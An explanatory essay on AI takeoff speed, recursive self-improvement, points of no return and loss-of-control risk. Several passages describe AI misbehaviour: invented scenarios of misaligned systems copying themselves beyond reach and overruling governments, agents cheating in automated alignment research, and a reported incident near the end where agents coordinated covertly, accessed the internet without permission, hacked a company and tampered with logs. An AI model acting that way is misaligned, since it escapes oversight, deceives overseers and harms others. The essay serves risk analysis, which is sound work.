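# How AI takeoff speed relates to catastrophic risk and the lock-in of bad outcomes

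## What takeoff speed measures

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of it.

People who worry about catastrophe care about the length of this interval largely because of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Current alignment methods are imperfect, and a short interval may leave little time to notice and repair a failure. Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with two other ideas. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to reach AGI or some other milestone. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, and it is the usual explanation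 of how a takeoff could be fast.

None of the milestones is precisely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power pointed to the 2030s.

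Forecasters also define their terms differently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) forecast superintelligence by 2030, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the word AGI for almost exactly the same thing. The same level of capability can therefore mark the end of takeoff for one forecaster and the start for another. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the forecaster Cotra (2026) adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is.

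### Speed, continuity and arrival date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by this interval in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. People now use these terms differently. In what Cotra describes as the classic fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of taking over its own research, while in the view now called slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Both timescales fall within Bostrom's moderate category.

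Takeoff speed measures how quickly AI goes from AGI to superintelligence. It does not depend on when AGI arrives or whether progress is smooth. For example, if AI reaches AGI in 2045 and then improves steeply but continuously, reaching superintelligence eight months later, the takeoff is fast. If AI instead reaches AGI in 2028 and improves in sudden jumps separated by flat years, reaching superintelligence only in 2043, the takeoff is slow, even though it begins seventeen years earlier.

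Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises from one chosen level to a higher one. It is separate from the timeline, which is when that rise happens. If the whole rise came earlier or later but took just as long, only the timeline would change. Takeoff speed is also separate from continuity. A continuous takeoff is one without sudden jumps in capability, and a takeoff that lasts fifteen years can be continuous or happen in several jumps.

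Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about the danger of extinction now expect AGI very soon but a very slow takeoff, or none at all. On that view, AI that automates science makes research modestly faster or only keeps it from slowing down. Two people who both expect AGI in 2028 can therefore have very different expectations about what happens afterward.

### Yardsticks that give different answers

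Nobody has a meter that reads "superintelligence", so forecasters have looked for things they can count.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a test that uses only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of about 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even Christiano's slow takeoff involves unprecedented economic growth, but the world would have several years of it before growth became much faster still.

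Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, measures takeoff from a point well short of AGI. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, takeoff starts when AI could automate 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their share of output in 2022, and ends when it could automate all of them. The length of this interval depends on a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train the more capable AI, and the speed is how quickly effective compute grows.

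Davidson's central estimate of the distance is about 3.5 factors of ten in effective compute. Effective compute had been growing by about one factor of ten a year, but he expected about 1.3 a year during the crossing, because AI would by then be helping to improve algorithms and chips. At that rate, the crossing takes roughly three years. His aggressive assumptions, a distance of one factor of ten and a speed of two a year, give six months. His conservative assumptions, a distance of eight factors of ten and a speed of 0.5 a year, give sixteen years. The model contains no sudden jumps, so it also illustrates how a continuous takeoff can be quick.

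The period Davidson measures ends about where Bostrom's begins, since AI that can do every task is AGI or something stronger. Davidson guesses that getting from there to superintelligence will more likely than not take less than twelve months. "Three years" and "under a year" can therefore both be correct reports of his view on takeoff speed, because they refer to different periods.

Cotra measures takeoff speed by the pace of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. One year of progress is defined as the average annual progress over roughly the last twenty years. The measure is how many of these years of progress would happen in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields. On the fast view, progress barely changes while AI is improving its own software, and then centuries' worth arrives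 in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate physical production, including the making of its own chips, before progress accelerates, so the rise is more gradual and people see it coming in the physical world. Sceptics expect not much more than one year of progress per calendar year.

A hypothetical scenario shows how much these measures can differ. In 2029, AI becomes able to do 20% of economic tasks. World output doubles between the start of 2031 and the end of 2034. At the start of 2036, AI can do every task, and ten weeks later software improvements alone have made it superintelligent. Permits, testing and factory construction limit physical technology to three years of progress per calendar year until 2038. Output first doubles within a single year in 2039.

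| Yardstick | What it measures | Reading in this future |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from AGI to superintelligence | Ten weeks: fast in today's usage |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output precedes a one-year doubling | It does: slow |
| Davidson | Time from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% | Seven years: more than twice his central estimate |
| Cotra | Years of physical technology gained per calendar year | Three, for the first two years: slow |

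Davidson's median results resemble this example. In them, world output is doubling every 8.4 years five years before full automation, every 2.4 years two years before, and every 0.7 years one year before. By rough interpolation, a complete four-year doubling finishes about nine months before the first one-year doubling. His three-year crossing, with superintelligence probably following less than a year later, therefore narrowly counts as slow on Christiano's test.

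That result depends on Davidson's stated assumption that people put AI to use as soon as it exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has argued that economic output is a poor guide because its growth lags behind the AI capability that causes it, as firms have to design products, test them and build factories. What matters for risk is the point of no return, after which people can no longer substantially change the outcome. AI capability also causes this, but the lag may be much shorter. Kokotajlo's example is a single very clever AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. At that price it cannot transform the world economy, but it might become the power behind a political faction.

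Kokotajlo also gives a historical example. By 1700 European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. He does not regard the example as conclusive, and he allows that the point of no return could come at the same time as the growth, or years after it. He claims that the two are only loosely connected, which seems right. This also applies, at least in part, to Cotra's measure, because in her version of the fast view, physical technology hardly advances during the months in which AI becomes superhuman.

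Kokotajlo prefers to call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return has small failures to learn from, widespread alarm, a variety of AI systems, and many capable developers instead of a few. This keeps attention on what people care about, but it builds the consequences into the definition. If "slow" means that warnings occur, then "slow takeoffs bring warnings" is true by definition and nobody can test it. Bostrom's measure is an interval of time, so it doesn't settle in advance whether slow takeoffs bring warnings. That is the main reason to prefer it for studying risk, although the interval's start and end are vague.

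### The loop in which AI improves AI

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rest on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and the machines it designed would be better at it still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and many writers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

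A common model of the loop is dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, k is a constant, and r is the strength of the feedback. If r equals 1, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is even slightly above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A would become infinite at a definite date. In versions that borrow from economics, r equals 1 + λ − β. The λ term shrinks when additional researchers get in one another's way, and β grows as new ideas become harder to find, so r is above 1 when λ is larger than β.

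*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this picture leaves out the fact that real improvement comes in rounds. One system helps to build the next, which must be trained before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that capability can go to infinity by a definite date only if it keeps rising without a ceiling and the rounds shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If rounds have any minimum length, capability cannot go to infinity by a definite date, however much each round adds.

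A toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, illustrates the condition. In the model, computing speed first doubles in two years, and the researchers are programs running on the computers. After that doubling they work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

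If we also assume that no round can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, just under four years in all, and each later doubling takes one month. Speed never becomes infinite, but it still multiplies by 4,096 in each following year, so ruling out a mathematical singularity does not rule out a fast takeoff.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. A loop that redesigns the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but it changes only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of gains. Better methods for training the underlying model take months to develop. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He sketches a plausible course in which progress starts at a human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles at a much faster steady pace, and finally levels off.

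The time between AGI and superintelligence depends on how many rounds separate them and how long each round lasts. If there were eight rounds, they would take four years at six months each, or less than six months at three weeks each. Nobody knows how many rounds there would be, but a company could measure how long each one takes, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report this. The length of a round also matters in the AI Futures Project's model. In August 2026 the project began to simulate the training run that a software improvement needs before it has any effect, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

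### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research has begun, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how strong it is. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

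Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR measured a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

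Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not apply well to messier work. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

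Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts, chiefly because of METR's findings. They use two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which makes it a demanding version of AGI.

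All the forecasters had come to think that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. Their estimates of the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Their separate methods gave median or central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also now expects very rapid progress soon.

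These forecasts are mostly about timelines, so they bear on speed only indirectly. If both milestones fall in 2027, less than a year separates AI that can replace the researchers from AI that can replace nearly all other knowledge workers. How long superintelligence would take after that is a separate question. The forecasters' own account also gives reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. Lifland and colleagues looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

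Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, had argued the other side in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doubts that this feedback loop can sustain itself. He argues that new ideas get harder to find and each further step takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to keep the present pace. On his reading of the data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway progress. He also argues that real research is harder than the tests AI does well on.

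Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research produces unusually many results that a machine can check, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, and that AI has advanced fastest where checking is easy. One of his critics replied that most of the work is in choosing a measure that cannot be gamed.

Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate, published less than six weeks later, makes his view that progress is steady harder to defend, but it doesn't refute his main argument. AI can double the pace of research once and then run into problems that are twice as hard, and while the doubling was happening it would look the same as the start of an explosion. Ord makes the general point that returns over a limited period cannot show whether a process will explode. Better data on the feedback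 loop itself would narrow the disagreement, and Naam asks for it too. Some of this data already exists, but METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers move faster.

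## Rapid harm, loss of control and the point of no return

Suppose superintelligence follows AGI within a year, as Davidson thinks likely. That would settle how fast AI improved. It would not settle how many people had died, who was in charge at the end of the year, or whether people could still change course. Five things can each be fast or slow, or come early or late:

- Capability growth is how quickly AI systems become able to do more. Takeoff speed measures one stretch of it.
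- The transfer of power is the passing of control over money, weapons, infrastructure and laws from the people who hold it now to AI systems, or to a small group using them.
- Physical harm is death, injury and destruction.
- The point of no return is when it becomes too late to change the outcome much.
- Persistence is how long the resulting state of the world lasts.

Mowshowitz forecasts several of these separately. He sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, but thinks humanity passing the point of no return that year is unlikely, though a realistic possibility. He also separates the question of when AI systems would visibly be in charge from the question of when everyone would be dead.

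### What makes a catastrophe existential

Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, as it could from some disasters that kill enormous numbers of people. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom described existential risks as those that threaten either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a civilisation that survives in a terrible form that people cannot escape.

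In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He judged the difference between the two wars to be much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. At today's population, about 80 million people would survive the 99% war, perhaps as many as were alive three thousand years ago, and their descendants could rebuild.

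Four invented cases show how the speed and permanence of harm combine. In the first, a small group uses an AI system to design a virus, which reaches every continent within weeks. Hospitals and supply chains fail in many countries, but enough farms, power stations and governments keep working for society to recover. A vaccine arrives in the second year, and thirty years later the world is richer and more populous than before the outbreak.

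In a sudden takeover, by contrast, AI systems that already run most data centres, military communications and electricity grids shut people out of all three within a few days. Some people die in the fighting and the blackouts. Afterwards the AI systems keep everyone fed but never again let people make important decisions.

Suppose AI replaces most office workers over fifteen years. Tax revenue falls along with wages, governments cut health care and pensions, and many people die younger as a result. Then voters elect governments that tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, and within a decade living standards rise above their old level.

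Finally, humans might lose control without any attack. Companies, courts and ministries might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better. After sixty years, elections would still take place but change nothing, and nobody would have the knowledge or the means to take back control.

| Case | Time the harm takes | Deaths | Can people recover? | Existential? |
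|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | One year | 400 million | Yes | No |
| Sudden takeover | Three days | 20,000 | No | Yes |
| Economic disruption | Fifteen years | 30 million | Yes | No |
| Slow loss of influence | Sixty years | None | No | Yes |

A case is existential if humanity permanently loses most of its potential, however many people die and however fast it happens. The two existential cases in the table are the fastest and the slowest, and neither is among the two deadliest. The table assumes that the loss is permanent in these two cases. Whether a real takeover or loss of influence would last depends on what keeps it in place.

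Permanence alone doesn't make an outcome a catastrophe either. If the AI systems governed kindly, someone who cares mainly about health and comfort might not count the slow loss of human influence as one. Whether it is one depends on how much of humanity's potential lies in people governing themselves.

A pandemic that killed 400 million people would be the deadliest event in history. It could also lock in a bad outcome, for instance if frightened governments gave AI systems emergency powers and could not take them back.

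### The date that matters

If harm can come long after the outcome is fixed, waiting for the harm is a mistake. Kokotajlo made this point in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), which considers people who plan careers in reducing AI risk and want to know how long they have. He argued that the date that matters is the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day may come years before the more obvious date, when AI systems rule the world, order people about and hold a monopoly on violence.

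He gives three examples of a world where AI has not taken over but it is already too late:

- One developer has a superhuman AI, still confined, that nobody knows how to align. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Nobody can oppose their AI except with another unaligned one. Conquest might take years, but nothing can now prevent it.
- Many weak and specialised AI systems are at work throughout the economy. Their capabilities are improving much faster than alignment methods, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep them out of powerful positions.
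- AI is still unimpressive except at persuasion. Propaganda has made public debate so tribal that no company or government will take AI risk seriously, or the people who worry about the risk have themselves become worse at finding the truth.

These examples have very different takeoff speeds. Kokotajlo describes the example in which AI systems have spread through the economy as the beginning of a slow takeoff. In the persuasion example, takeoff need not have begun. So a slow takeoff does not by itself postpone the point of no return.

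Other people who fear superintelligence place the point of no return at the moment someone switches one on before solving alignment. On this view, described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), nobody could ever regain control over it or change its goals. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined AI, the point of no return comes even earlier, before the rivals have built the AI that will do the damage.

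His other two examples are less convincing as points of *no* return, because political opposition can collapse after a frightening accident and public debate can recover. Both examples describe worlds where reducing the risk has become very hard rather than impossible.

### When influence fades gradually

Kokotajlo allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. Critics regard this as a serious objection to the idea of a point of no return, because if people lose a little influence every year, any date chosen for that point reflects an arbitrary threshold.

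To illustrate the objection with made-up numbers, suppose the best effort anyone could make in 2027 would raise the chance of a good outcome by 40 percentage points, and that this effect halves every year. It falls from 10 points in 2029 to 5 in 2030, and from 1.25 in 2032 to 0.625 in 2033, but never reaches zero. Someone who considers anything below 8 points negligible would date the point of no return to 2030, while someone who would still work for a single point would date it to 2033.

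But influence could also drop suddenly. If AI systems copied themselves beyond anyone's reach in March 2030, it might fall from 35 points to almost nothing within a week, and every sensible threshold would put the point of no return at the same date. Influence can also rise for a while as people learn more about which measures work.

The date also depends on who is acting. A government that can close data centres may keep its influence long after a small research group has lost its own. It depends on the planned measure too, because some measures take longer than others. Suppose that from January 2032 nobody will be able to switch off the most powerful AI systems. An emergency shutdown that takes one day can wait until the end of 2031. A two-year research programme must start by January 2030, and negotiations for a treaty that takes four years to agree must start by January 2028. If AGI arrives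 in January 2031, both the research and the negotiations must start before takeoff begins.

This version of the idea holds despite the objection. Each plan has a latest useful starting date, which comes before the harm, even if there is no single date for all of humanity that a forecaster could predict. Mowshowitz similarly expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return.

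### What counts as losing control

Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape events, which resembles having passed the point of no return. One of the most widely used definitions is broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risk by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses the term for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible".

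*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its framework on the difference between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. In the first case, the point of no return has not passed, and people need a plan to contain the AI systems and then remove them. Gruetzemacher proposes attacking what the systems depend on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The most drastic measures would shut down power and production, doing catastrophic damage to society to prevent an existential outcome. Regaining control could therefore kill far more people than the sudden takeover described above.

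If regaining control is impossible, Gruetzemacher expects the outcome to last indefinitely, but he notes that it need not be extinction or even a catastrophe. He also thinks that preparation can, in some cases, make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible. For example, people could build hardware that will not run an autonomous system without cryptographic authorisation, and keep physical switches that cut off its power. If he is right, the point of no return depends partly on what people build beforehand.

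Other definitions of loss of control use different thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and includes both AI systems that undermine control and people who passively give it up. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found so little agreement on a definition that they proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

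The definitions differ on two of the four invented cases. The pandemic and the economic disruption are not losses of control under any of them, because people could still stop the AI systems. The sudden takeover fits the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but has no obvious place in the scheme of Stix and colleagues, since it is permanent and kills few people. The slow loss of influence counts under the Singapore Consensus, but Bengio and colleagues mostly set such passive cases aside, and Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

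Claims about how likely or how sudden a loss of control would be are hard to compare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the scenarios it examines as only weakly plausible but recommends monitoring the abilities that could lead to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Neither conclusion rules out a rare but sudden takeover.

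Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for an active loss of control. AI systems must be capable of undermining control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Takeoff speed directly concerns only the first condition. A fast takeoff may also affect the other two, by leaving less time to correct a system's goals or by tempting companies to deploy it quickly, but those effects need separate arguments.

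People can still have control over AI while its capabilities grow rapidly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the relationship between capability and control as a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is the capability of AI systems to affect the world and C_control is society's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt them. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that capability starts at 20 and control at 60, and that control fails when capability overtakes it. If capability rises by 10 a year and control by 5, capability takes eight years to catch up. If capability rises by 45 a year instead, it catches up in one year if control still rises by 5, but never catches up if control also rises by 45.

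### Five dates in one future

In this imaginary future, all five things happen at different times. AGI arrives in March 2030 and superintelligence in November. Companies use AI widely and life mostly improves, but nobody notices that some of the systems are misaligned.

| Date | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2030 | AI becomes superintelligent, eight months after AGI | End of this stretch of capability growth |
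| June 2033 | Copies of a misaligned system have spread to so many private data centres that no government or alliance could find them all | Point of no return |
| 2036 | After armies and utilities have come to rely on the copies, the copies begin to overrule governments | Transfer of power |
| 2041 | The AI systems divert water and farmland to their own purposes, and famine begins | Physical harm |
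| 2090, or never | The AI systems break down, or they never do | Persistence |

In June 2033 the copies control nothing important and nobody has been harmed. An observer who waited for a visible takeover would raise the alarm three years too late, and one who waited for deaths would be eight years too late. Measuring only takeoff speed would show a fast takeoff of eight months but not what happened afterward.

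Whether the catastrophe is existential depends on the last row. Suppose the AI systems break down in 2090 and two billion survivors rebuild. Then June 2033 was the point of no return for the takeover and the famine, but not for the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Anyone who gives a date for the point of no return therefore needs to say which outcome becomes unavoidable then.

The order could also be different. An AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions before AGI exists. In a sudden takeover, the transfer of power and the first deaths might happen within hours of each other.

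### How capability becomes power

In the imaginary future, AI systems are superintelligent for more than five years before they overrule anyone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known reasons to expect such a delay in their 2025 essay and newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which they distinguish from intelligence.

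Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long series of steps between a more capable AI and its effects on society. Researchers develop a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step can go only so fast, and many of the limits lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. An AI model does not remove that kind of obstacle by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people have many opportunities to shape the outcome, even if AI improves itself, and need not worry so much about how fast capabilities grow. Kapoor said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world.

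The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, which the forecasters expect to produce AI so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about its limits will no longer matter. They also dispute that adoption will be slow, because they think the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, hospitals and courts, are among the most cautious. The forecasters care chiefly about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users of their own models, face little regulation and already use new models at once. The forecasters accept that robots and factories face more barriers, but expect a superintelligence to help overcome them, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

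The two sides even disagree about how far AI had spread by 2025. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, often for chores such as transcribing notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. These figures measure ordinary adoption, so they provide little evidence about a takeover, which might need only a few armies or data centres.

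Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. People who expect slow adoption of AI cite this as a precedent. Those who expect rapid adoption reply that a superintelligent AI could help to install itself, which electricity could not do.

The delay between an AI system gaining capability and gaining power probably varies with the kind of power. To run a steelworks, it would need machinery, materials and workers or robots. A capable AI system could move money, break into computers, copy itself or persuade people over a network without building anything, so purely digital power can follow capability much sooner.

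Intelligence alone doesn't give an AI system power, even in the digital world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models an AI's ability to act as limited first by control, then by knowledge, and only then by intelligence. However intelligent an AI system is, it cannot empty a bank account that it can't access or doesn't know exists. Defenders may also speed up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes this point about cybersecurity, where AI could find and repair weaknesses as quickly as other AI exploits them.

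Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The concession matters more now because METR found evidence in October 2026 that AI was already accelerating AI research. Their point about outside limits remains strong for hospitals, factories and air traffic control, where people decide whether to give an AI access.

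This argument is weaker for an AI system that takes access nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor address that danger with a separate claim, that people can control AI without aligning it and that doing so is not especially hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that this can work while AI is close to human level, but doubts that it would work against a superintelligence. If control holds, people can keep an AI's power years behind its capability by carefully choosing what to connect it to and what to permit it to do, but if control fails, the lag could be as short as the time a superintelligence needs to break in.

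## Whether less time means more risk

The usual argument for a slow takeoff is that people need time to learn how to align and govern AI, and a fast one gives them less. But this argument rests on several premises, each of which could be false, and waiting has its own dangers.

In a 2014 article, Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed that people had debated at length how fast takeoff was likely to be, but had said much less about which speed they should want. The two researchers preferred a slow takeoff. With points that others have added since, the case for a longer interval has four premises:

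1. While it lasts, researchers can study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones.
2. The danger becomes harder to ignore, so many more people work on it.
3. Each generation of AI helps to align the next.
4. Governments and companies have time to respond.

### What people could do with the time

Cotton-Barratt and Ord called the safety research of their day nearsighted because nobody knew what form AGI would take. Work done in 2014 might therefore not help with the systems people eventually built. During a slow takeoff, researchers would have closely related systems to study and could tailor their work to them, which might make it several times more valuable.

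They put even more weight on the amount of safety work. If AGI seemed imminent, public support for this work might match support for work on climate change, and the total amount might grow hundreds of times over. For example, if each hour of research became three times as useful and there were 200 times as many hours, the research would be 600 times as useful in total.

Many of the extra researchers in a slow takeoff would not particularly fear a takeover. A company whose AI misleads its customers has a commercial reason to fix it, so ordinary businesses would do a lot of alignment work. People who do fear a takeover could then concentrate on whatever those businesses neglect. In a fast takeoff, the same problems might never show up in ordinary products, and the people who fear a takeover would have to do most of the work.

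But companies mostly fix the faults that customers can see. If developers train an AI on users' approval, they may remove its visible faults and leave the hidden ones, or even teach it to hide its faults. Many fixes also work for only one product. Developers could make a thousand small corrections to get a self-driving car to behave well in a simulator and learn little about how to align a more general system. Estimates based on the number of researchers therefore overstate how much people would learn from a slow takeoff.

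Extra people also can't replace time completely. If a solution needs six years of experiments that build on one another, a five-year takeoff is too short however many people take part. Every developer then has to learn and accept the solution, which can take a long time, as it did when scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that work done in sequence has advantages, but they expect the total amount of work to matter more. A slow takeoff would allow more work in sequence and more work in total.

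AI could do much of the research itself, in which case even a fast takeoff might have plenty of labour. In September 2026 Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and 17 others roughly estimated how much, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI agent generates about 500,000 tokens to do one day of a researcher's work. That gives OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If OpenAI assigned 1% of that workforce to alignment, it would get about 17,000 researcher-years in a month.

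It is hard to know whether to trust the results of automated alignment research. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), which Anthropic published, AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten specific alignment failures. The experimenters monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a step that broke the rules. The rate is low, but undetected cheating would be especially harmful in alignment research because developers would rely on a method that only appears to work. An AI capable of solving alignment might also be able to fool the people checking its work.

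The pace of safety research also matters less than how it compares with the pace of everything else. Lermen (2026) argues that automating research will probably speed up capabilities much more than alignment. Ord adds that an intelligence explosion could outrun deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand what is happening. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, but he hopes AI systems will work out the answer during the explosion itself.

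Institutions act more slowly than researchers. Laws and physical safeguards can take years to put in place, so in an eight-month takeoff only those begun well beforehand would help. Whether governments would use the extra time in a slower takeoff depends partly on whether incidents alarm them.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people who can influence the speed of takeoff should push for a slow one, because it would probably go better. But they argued that safety researchers should prepare for a fast one, because less work will be done in total if takeoff is fast, so each contribution will count for more. One extra year of research adds 1% to a total of 100 years, but only 0.005% to a total of 20,000.

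Cotton-Barratt and Ord also gave the example of AI that copies the structure of the brain, which would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear design. For the same reason, it might be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought the lower chance of a fast takeoff could be a reason to prefer brain-like AI. But some of what slows an AI down may also make it difficult to study, which is in tension with their premise that a slow takeoff lets people study the systems.

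### How speed could add to the danger

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes three ways in which an explosion could make AI more dangerous.

Threats could arrive faster than society can adapt to them. This matters most where defence depends on physical work. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient. Models that can help make biological weapons might also appear before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

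Humans could also lose oversight. As AI takes over AI research, people have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system could then sabotage the training of its successors or break out of containment. The paper's example of a breakout is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

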